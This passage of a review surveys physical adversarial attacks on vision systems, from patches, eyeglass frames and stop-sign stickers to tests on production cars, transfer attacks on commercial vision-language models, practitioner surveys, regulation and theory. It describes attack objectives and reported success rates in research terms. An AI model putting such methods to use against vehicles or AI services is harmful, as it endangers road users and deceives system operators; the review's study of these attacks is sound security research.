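An attacker who does not mind being noticed can drop the limit on visible changes. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used a variant of EOT to design a sticker that makes a classifier report a chosen class in any scene. Their objective is

$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T,\;l\sim L}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\Big]$$

where A takes the patch p, rotates or rescales it according to t, and pastes it into the image x at location l. Because the average includes many images, the patch cannot rely on any particular background. It takes advantage of the way image classifiers work: they have to choose one label even if a picture shows several things, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

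Brown and colleagues designed patches to make networks classify pictures as toasters. They tested each patch size on 400 ImageNet pictures, placing the patch at random. They optimised one patch against five networks together, and it fooled those same networks. They optimised another against four networks and tested it on a fifth to which the attack had no access. Both worked far better than the control, an ordinary picture of a toaster. The control separates the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of showing the network an object of the target class.

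The team tested the patch systematically in digital images, but the physical test was only a demonstration. The network VGG16 classified a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the team placed a printed patch on the table, the network's answer changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The team also tried the patch in other scenes, but did not report how often it worked.

### Eyeglass frames and printable colours

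A patch that looks like modern art may not arouse suspicion on a table, but it would attract attention on someone's face. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues limited the perturbation to printed eyeglass frames. They studied two goals: dodging, where the wearer wants the system to mistake them for anyone else, and impersonation, where the wearer wants it to recognise them as one particular person.

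The team adapted a published face-recognition network to identify people who could take part in the tests. One version recognised ten people and another recognised 143, both with about 97% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The first three authors then wore frames designed with full knowledge of these networks. Dodging succeeded at least 80% of the time for all three. Two wearers impersonated their randomly chosen targets in about 88% of attempts, but the third succeeded in only 16%.

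These figures come from only three wearers. They show that the attack is possible and that its success can depend strongly on the wearer and the target, but they are a poor guide to how often it would work for other people. Eykholt and colleagues also note that pose, distance and lighting varied little in these tests. *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), by the team that ran the tests, used a neural network to design new eyeglasses and reported improvements over earlier attacks.

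Colour was another difficulty, since a printer cannot reproduce every colour that a computer can choose. Sharif and colleagues therefore introduced a non-printability score, which Eykholt and colleagues give as

$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\ \prod_{p'\in P}|\hat p-p'|$$

R(δ) is the set of colours in the perturbation and P is the set of colours that the printer can produce. For each colour in the perturbation, the score multiplies together that colour's distances to all the printable colours. If the colour is printable, one of these distances is zero, so the product is zero. Suppose a printer can produce only two shades of grey, 0.2 and 0.8. A shade of 0.8 adds 0.6 × 0 = 0 to the score, and a shade of 0.5 adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Adding this score to the loss steers the search towards colours that the printer can reproduce.

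Attackers can add a similar penalty for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because a camera tends to blur them. The usual choice is total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i+1,j})^2+(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i,j+1})^2}$$

The indices i and j give a pixel's row and column. Total variation is zero within a patch of uniform colour and very high in a fine checkerboard. Larger, smoother shapes are more likely to remain visible when blurred or seen from a distance.

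### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues combined several of these ideas to attack classifiers of road signs. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, solves

$$\min_\delta\ \lambda\,\|M\cdot\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\Big[L\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

The mask M is one where the attacker may place stickers and zero elsewhere. The first term keeps the change small, and the second keeps its colours printable. The third is the average loss for the target class over pictures xᵢ of the sign. Some are real photographs taken at different distances and angles, and others include artificial changes of brightness and position. Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in each picture. Athalye and colleagues used only simulated views, which may miss some physical effects.

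To decide where the stickers should go, the team first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. This concentrated the changes where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then shaped the mask to cover those areas and look like graffiti.

The researchers trained two classifiers. LISA-CNN recognised 17 kinds of US signs with 91% accuracy, and GTSRB-CNN recognised German signs, plus the US stop sign, with 95.7% accuracy. They tried to make the classifiers label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by tests, they filmed it with a phone on a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame.

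| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary photos labelled as target | Drive-by frames labelled as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | not reported |
| Black and white block stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Black and white block stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

LISA-CNN recognised the unaltered sign in every baseline frame. Taking every fifteenth frame instead of every tenth made no significant difference, so the results do not seem to come from a lucky choice of frames. However, frames from one drive are closely related, and in the stationary tests a single photo changes the success rate by almost seven percentage points. Some of the successes were also narrow. From five feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the target class a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31.

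The team cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it did in the pictures used for the attack. When they later cropped the pictures partly at random, the block stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave a wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Precise cropping therefore helped the attacker get the target label but was not necessary to cause an error.

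### The dispute over moving cameras and detectors

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that physical attacks might fail because a self-driving car has to detect a sign before classifying it, and its camera captures the sign many times as the car approaches. They tested YOLO, an object detector that draws boxes around the objects in a scene and labels each one. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs using three digital attacks, printed the results on A4 paper, and photographed the sheets from two distances.

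| Printed stop sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated small steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

From 0.5 metres, two of the attacks cut the detection rate roughly in half. From 1.5 metres, none of them had a clear effect, but YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, which left little room to see one. Some other perturbations remained effective at the longer distance. On 30 signs perturbed against a separate sign classifier, the fast gradient sign attack lowered the detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues suggest that these perturbations were coarser and so easier for a camera to pick up from further away.

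They also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one case it reported a sports ball, but only in two frames. They concluded that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

These perturbations were designed for single images, so the experiment did not show that a physical attack designed for many views would fail. Lu and colleagues left that question open. They also acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was inefficient, because it tried to change all the detector's outputs, including many unrelated to stop signs. The turtle and the stop-sign stickers showed that a perturbation can work across many views, but they showed this only for classifiers.

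In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the pictures and videos of the stickered signs, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives examples and videos instead of detection rates because the team thought the effect was too obvious to need statistics.

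"Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs" argues that a classifier on a cropped sign is easier to fool than a detector, for several reasons. Tight cropping and resizing remove most of the effect of distance and angle, so the stickers appear in almost the same place in every input to the classifier. A detector's boxes are less accurate, so the stickers shift around inside them. The classifiers of Eykholt and colleagues also used inputs of only 32×32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64×64, so an attacker may need to change more pixels to fool YOLO. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings, which cropping removes.

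The dispute ended with successful attacks on detectors, including one by the sceptics themselves. In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, used frames from 12 videos of stop signs to find a pattern q that minimised

$$\Phi(q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{b\in B_i(q)}\phi(b)$$

Bᵢ(q) is the set of boxes that Faster R-CNN identifies as stop signs in frame i when the sign carries the pattern q, and φ(b) is the detector's score for box b. The formula uses the highest score because the attack fails if even one box still identifies the sign. The team made three patterns, all of which reliably fooled the detector when inserted digitally into videos. When printed as signs, two fooled it only occasionally. The third, which looked much less like a normal stop sign, worked better. The same approach hid faces from a face detector in digital videos.

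Eykholt's group extended its method to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), aiming to make YOLO v2 miss a stop sign completely. A poster succeeded in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors, and stickers succeeded in 85.0% and 63.5%. *ShapeShifter* (2018) adapted EOT to attack Faster R-CNN, using large changes that a person would probably notice but still recognise as part of a stop sign. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), these attacks are so visible because changes must be large for a camera to pick them up, and because any change stands out on a road sign's plain surface.

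The evidence supports part of each side's claims. Small perturbations and stickers designed to fool a classifier did not fool standard detectors, but larger patterns designed for detectors did.

A per-frame success rate does not show how a car would respond. At a 63.5% success rate, the detector still found the sign in more than a third of frames. A system that tracks objects might recognise the sign in time to stop if those frames were consecutive as the car approached, but a majority vote across frames could reject the detections if they were scattered among the misses. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking makes attacks harder, but that carefully designed ones can still succeed. Other researchers have tested production vehicles, which addresses the question more directly.

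### Tests on thousands of signs

Physical experiments are slow, so most of them cover very few objects. *REAP* (Hingun, 2022) addresses this with a benchmark of more than 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs. The software digitally inserts a patch into each photograph and adjusts it to the sign's position, angle and lighting. This is more realistic than pasting a patch flat onto a picture, although nobody prints or photographs the patch.

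The results suggested that patches may be less dangerous than earlier research implied. An attack's success in simpler simulations also did not predict its success in this benchmark. This is a serious problem for digital tests of physical attacks, because even the ranking of two attacks may depend on how researchers simulate the scene.

*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) searches for one arrangement of plain black or white stickers that works in the same place on every street sign, so that an attacker would not have to design stickers for each sign. The stickers are easy to make and need no special printer. The study reports the average confidence of the classifier's outputs for one and two stickers, which is a different measure from the share of camera frames in which a moving car would misread a sign.

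### Controls, replication and easier attacks

A hundred photographs of one turtle measure how reliably that turtle fools the network, but give little evidence about other objects. In Athalye and colleagues' simulations, the success rates of the 200 solid objects had a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points. Success can therefore depend heavily on the choice of object and target, and two printed objects are too few to measure this variation.

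The success rates for eyeglasses, printed objects and stop signs all come from white-box attacks. Eykholt and colleagues describe black-box attacks with their method as an open question. In a demonstration, Kurakin and colleagues fooled a phone app with printouts made for a different network, but they reported no success rate. An attacker who cannot inspect the target may succeed considerably less often.

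The most important control missing from the stop-sign experiment is a sign with ordinary stickers. Eykholt and colleagues counted a photo as a success only if the classifier had correctly labelled the unaltered sign from the same position. This rules out distance and angle as the cause of the error, but arbitrary stickers of the same size might also have caused errors. The missing control matters less for targeted attacks, since random stickers would be unlikely to produce the same speed limit label from 15 positions. It matters more when any error counts as a success, or when the goal is to hide the sign, since covering enough of the sign would hide it without a computed pattern.

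Direct replications are rare. Lu and colleagues reused the stop-sign videos but changed the system under attack, so their result limits the original claim without contradicting it. The stop-sign poster experiment partly repeated the printout experiment, but it used a stronger method and confined the changes to the sign. The 2024 printout test came closest to repeating Kurakin's, and in it the plain digital perturbations no longer worked once printed.

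*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raises a more basic objection to the stop-sign scenario. Computing and printing adversarial stickers takes expertise, but anyone can put a bag over a sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Signs also blow down in the wind, and some junctions that should have a sign don't. Self-driving cars therefore need to handle a missing stop sign safely, whether or not anyone attacks their classifier.

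## Commercial systems, incidents and surveys of practitioners

The road-sign attacks described so far targeted models that researchers had trained or downloaded. A production car runs a model that its manufacturer keeps secret, so an attacker usually has to develop the attack on another model and rely on it transferring to the car's. Other software in the car also controls what the driver sees and when.

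### Four cars and three attacks

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested such attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. All four came from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The researchers presented the results at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2025. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five models without revealing which four they had tested.

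The team wanted to hide a sign so that the car would not show it on its display. They chose three attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, adapted for detectors, and one attack each from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). Nobody had published the code for these attacks, so the team rebuilt all three. On the models used in the original papers, one rebuilt attack did clearly better than the original, and the other two came within three percentage points of theirs.

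The researchers computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, so the five pairings of car and sign, three attacks and two detectors gave 30 combinations. The team drove past each altered sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

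| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers of Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car in all three drives, but no attack hid a speed limit sign from that car. The attack with the best published record, which had earlier fooled an unidentified commercial car, fooled none of the four cars.

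Three drives are too few to measure the success rate of any one combination, since an attack that works half the time would still fail in all three drives one time in eight. But the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed in all 84 drives, so their average success rate was probably low under these conditions. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognising cars sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

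### Cars that remember signs

The success rate may be low partly because many cars store a sign in memory once they have detected it. Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, whereas ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds.

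To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the camera could recognise the sign. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. Suppose the approach contains m such moments and the attack works at moment j with probability fⱼ. In simplified form, the team's model gives

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

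If an attack has a 0.5 probability of success at each of five moments during an approach, it hides a real sign in 3% of approaches but makes a false one appear in 97%. The average success rate per camera frame, which most earlier papers reported, is 50% in both cases.

Wang and colleagues printed the three attacks and tested them outdoors against public detectors. They used the model to estimate how often each attack would hide a stop sign throughout a vehicle's approach at 25 to 35 miles per hour.

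| Attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers of Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The white-box stickers hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. Their high average success rate obscures how poorly they worked at close range, where a car that can store earlier detections would notice the sign and remember it.

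These estimates are probably too low. The formula treats the moments as independent, but successive views of a sign look alike, so an attack that works at one moment is more likely to work at the next. The slow drives on the roof may also have made hiding the sign harder than it would be in traffic. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but only about 4.5 seconds at 25, so it has fewer chances to detect the sign.

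Memory cannot explain the whole result, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled has it. Another likely cause is that attacks built on public detectors transferred poorly to the manufacturers' models, but the researchers could not inspect those models to check.

### False signs

If the cars' memory matters, attacks that create false signs should succeed more often on the road than attacks that hide real ones. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to make pictures that resemble advertisements or street art but that sign detectors mistake for traffic signs. When they drove two production cars past the pictures, ten times in each scenario, the cars displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit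 or "children crossing" sign in 97% of the drives.

The result fits the prediction, but it comes from a preprint that shares authors with the four-car study. The preprint also used a newer attack on different cars, so the difference in success is not due to memory alone. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the team's pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. In the view of about a fifth of respondents, therefore, the detector may not have made a mistake.

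Neither study shows how a car would behave after the error, because both recorded only what appeared on the display. Ma and colleagues made a simulated car stop for a false stop sign in all ten trials, but no real car braked in their tests.

### Earlier tests and the companies' replies

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports what it describes as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, in which printed signs consistently fooled a car's sign recognition in real driving.

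In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported an attack on the classifier that reads speed limit signs in the Mobileye camera of two Tesla models from 2016. McAfee's researchers began with four computed stickers that had fooled their own webcam classifier. When these also fooled the car, they removed stickers until only a strip of black tape about two inches long was left. The tape extended the middle bar of the "3" on a 35 mph sign, and the car read the sign as 85 mph. A Tesla with a suitable version of cruise control then began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

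The successful attack did not need gradients. Someone could have found it by trial and error, because a 3 with a longer middle bar looks a little like an 8. The attack required the driver to switch on cruise control by double-tapping a lever, and McAfee itself called the research highly academic.

McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye of its findings roughly 90 days or more before publication. Neither announced plans to fix the existing cameras, though Mobileye said newer versions dealt with the problem. A 2020 vehicle with the latest camera was not fooled in testing that McAfee called very limited. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, told Fortune (2020) that the weakness was not specific to Tesla or Mobileye.

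Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a Tesla Model S with 2018 software. In one, an adversarial image shown to the car's camera switched on the windscreen wipers, which rely on a neural network that recognises wet weather, a task similar to image classification. In another, stickers on the road misled the lane recognition system and sent the car into the lane for oncoming traffic. This system locates lane markings, so image-classification benchmarks do not measure the kind of error it made.

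The lab also steered the car with a wireless gamepad, but only after breaking into the car's computer. According to NDTV (2019), Tesla said that security updates had fixed this flaw and that the other findings were not real-world concerns. The South China Morning Post quoted Tesla as arguing, about the lane markings, that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. This safeguard is outside the vision system and depends on the driver reacting in time.

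*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) examines safeguards in OpenPilot. Patches aimed at its lane centring and cruise control often made it fail to detect the vehicle in front at close range. But OpenPilot also braked late without any attack, so some of the danger came from ordinary faults.

### Image services and vision-language models

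Online image services are easier to test than cars, because anyone can send them pictures. Researchers have reported attacks that succeed over 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, 2025) attacked commercial services and found the attacks less effective than such papers suggest. They blame several common mistakes in earlier experiments. Most of those experiments used models running on the researchers' own computers.

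Vision-language models are a newer target. They answer questions about pictures, so people can use them to identify what a picture shows. Attackers again rely on adversarial examples transferring from open models.

The boldest claim is a success rate of over 90% against three OpenAI models, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. It appears in the full title of *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which *SGHA-Attack* (2026) lists among earlier research. This rate is not comparable with a classifier's error rate. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a vision-language model may write a whole paragraph, so researchers have to decide how wrong it must be for the attack to count as a success. *PhysPatch* (2025), which tested patches in driving scenes on commercial models, used a score threshold of 0.5 for scene descriptions and 0.7 for driving decisions. Lowering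 either threshold could raise the success rate even if the models' answers stayed the same.

Other experiments suggest that commercial models are harder to fool than open ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that plain transfer attacks were less effective on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. The researchers therefore computed each perturbation on several open models at once and on randomly varied copies of the image. With these additions, their method beat the earlier attacks on all three commercial models.

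The evidence from July 2025 is much more limited. In a preliminary test for *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025), GPT-4V classified altered pictures of cats as dogs. The perturbations were generated using Florence-2, an open model. The paper gives examples but no success rate, so it shows that such transfer can happen but not how often. By July 2026, researchers had moved on to smaller commercial models, and *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) includes GPT-4.1-Nano, GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5-Mini among its targets. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and the old success rates may not apply to them.

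### What real attackers do

Researchers carried out all the attacks above. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use simpler tactics, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or computed gradients. The database's entry on the Keen Lab research, *Incident 159*, is now classified as an "issue" because it does not meet the criteria for an incident.

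The team then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The team examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that security experts had known for decades. The project page for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

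This is rare direct evidence about real attackers, but it comes from one company and one kind of detector. The sample would also miss very successful attacks, because it includes only pages the detector was uncertain about, and such an attack would make the detector confident that a malicious page was harmless.

A 2021 contest suggests why attackers may not need gradients. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the number of queries alone does not show how much time people spent.

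Apruzzese and colleagues center their argument on cost. They expect attackers to choose the cheapest method that works and defenders to prepare for the most likely threats. Research has paid little attention to cost. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning, and only three of those gave a cost in money. Real systems also have several layers. Facebook's spam filter, for example, combines machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past every layer.

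### Surveys, and why silence proves little

Practitioners seem to share this view. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 of them for *"Why do so?"* (2022). Grosse's presentation of the results at a research seminar in July 2022 gave Apruzzese and colleagues the impression that practitioners did not see most of the attacks in the literature as a problem. Apruzzese and colleagues repeatedly heard from people in industry that "real attackers guess".

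A larger survey, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), asked 271 practitioners how their organisations use AI and compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied types of attack. All six types could apply in practice, but research often assumed that attackers have information about a system they would seldom have in reality.

Surveys measure what practitioners know and worry about, and practitioners may not know about every attack. If someone alters a picture to get it past a filter, the result looks like an ordinary mistake by the filter. Even a company that recognises an attack may prefer not to disclose it. According to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot Hack Raises New Self-Driving Car Concerns*, Tesla said it had never seen a customer affected by any of Keen Lab's findings, but that statement also covers only the cases Tesla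 could identify.

If 100 attacks had taken place and each had a 1% chance of reaching a public database, the chance that the database would contain none of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An empty record is therefore weak evidence that attacks are absent. It is somewhat better evidence against attacks with dramatic results, such as car crashes, because investigators look for their causes. Apruzzese and colleagues are similarly cautious about whether real attackers compute gradients: "We cannot prove it (yet)."

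### How NIST and the EU treat these attacks

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2, classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks, which change the input to a trained model. It distinguishes them from poisoning attacks, which tamper with the model's training. The taxonomy gives researchers and companies a common vocabulary but does not require anyone to test for either kind of attack.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, is legally binding and requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) cites the article's fifth paragraph as explicitly requiring protection from adversarial attacks. The same paragraph also covers model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality, according to *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk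 Sources* (2026).

The Act does not specify how much robustness is enough, and it sets no norm, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. Under Recital 76, reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), providers should take security measures that suit the risks and account for the surrounding computer systems. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the definition of robustness is still too vague and that it is unclear how detailed the standards will be.

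An amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed providers' duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 2 of the Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, so Article 15 does not apply directly to the sign-recognition systems that researchers have attacked.

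Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. This could reveal attacks that companies would otherwise not disclose, if someone recognises the failure as an attack.

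## Theory and feature experiments: why small perturbations work

The experiments so far show that small perturbations work, but not why. In particular, they don't explain why random noise does far less harm than computed perturbations, or why perturbations often transfer between networks. Some proposed explanations concern the network, some the training data, and some the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

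### Small changes that add up

The first explanations blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. A linear classifier with weights w gives an image the score w·x, and a perturbation η (eta) changes that score by w·η. The fast gradient sign method makes this change as large as an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows:

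$$w\cdot\eta=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon m n$$

Here n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 weights of size 0.05 and ε is 8/255. The attack shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.09, which is 55 times smaller. A lead of 2 between two classes would survive the random noise but not the attack, although both change every pixel by the same amount.

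On this account, the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact size. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image further and further along the attack direction, the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range. The account also predicts that adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained for the same task should learn similar weights. To test this, the team attacked a deep network and showed the resulting images to two simpler models, a linear classifier and a strongly non-linear RBF network, which responds only to inputs close to stored patterns. Among images that both models got wrong, the linear classifier chose the deep network's wrong class 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

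An ensemble of twelve networks misclassified 91.1% of MNIST digits attacked with ε = 0.25. Averaging the networks should have removed these errors if they came from random quirks of each network.

The strict version of the linear account has since failed a direct test. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how a network's output changes along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example. Networks built from simple non-linear functions are often piecewise linear, and the strict account requires both images to lie in the same linear piece. They did not, and the line between them crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. The output can still rise steadily if its slope changes only slightly from piece to piece, so small changes may add up even where the output is not exactly linear.

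*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) raises another objection to the linear account, which is that less linear classifiers are not more robust. The account also doesn't explain why training produces large weights on thousands of pixels, only why such weights are dangerous.

### High-dimensional geometry

According to a second group of explanations, any classifier with a few errors must have errors close to most images. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Spheres* with an artificial dataset of points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

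After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The team then ran PGD, letting it move points only along their own sphere so that the correct label could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is a property of high-dimensional spaces that mathematicians call concentration of measure. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point one chooses as the north pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap around the pole that covers only 1% of the surface reaches down to a height of about 0.10 above the equator. Most points on the sphere are therefore close to the cap. A cap is also the arrangement that keeps errors as far as possible from the average point,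 so errors of any other shape would be at least as close. This gives a limit that applies to every model:

$$\text{average distance to the nearest error}\ \lesssim\ \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}$$

Here p is the accuracy on the inner sphere, which must be at least 50%, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. To double that distance, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

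Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three designs and found that their errors were about as far away as the limit allows. But errors are avoidable. A network with a design well suited to spheres learned a perfect solution when it had unlimited training data, and it had no adversarial examples.

Photographs and handwritten digits do not lie evenly on a sphere. For MNIST, the team constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits, yet the average ℓ2 distance from a digit to the set is 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to an error was only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows much more robust classifiers with about the same accuracy.

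Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. All such images together form a cube with one dimension per value. Take a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. In the ℓ2 norm, the geometric result behind their theorem implies that a random image of this class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with a probability of at least

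$$1-U_c\,\big[1-\Phi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon)\big]$$

The constant U_c is the ratio of the class's highest density to the density of an even spread over the whole cube. Its minimum is 1, which occurs when every pixel is independent and uniformly random, so the images look like static. With U_c = 1 and the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, the formula gives 89.5%.

The guarantee disappears quickly for more structured images. If each of the 3,072 values in a class's images could vary over only half its range, the class would fill 1/2^3,072 of the cube, U_c would be 2^3,072, and the formula would guarantee nothing for budgets below about 26, more than 50 times the standard one. (A sharper version of the formula gives a stronger guarantee if the classifier assigns the class a very small part of the cube.) In the ℓ∞ norm, the guarantee is weak even for static. At a budget of 8/255 it is only 53%, and ordinary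 errors account for 50 points of that.

The two results also define adversarial examples differently, according to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026). Some theorems, such as the one on spheres, concern points that the classifier gets wrong. Others, including Shafahi's, count any nearby point that the classifier labels differently, even if the correct label has changed too.

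Shafahi and colleagues asked whether larger images are inherently more vulnerable. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same if the budget grows in proportion to the ℓ2 length of the images. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged digits, although both kinds of image had nearly the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136). The complexity of the images seems to matter more than their size. This also qualifies the linear account, in which the shift εmn grows with the number of pixels only if the weights do not shrink.

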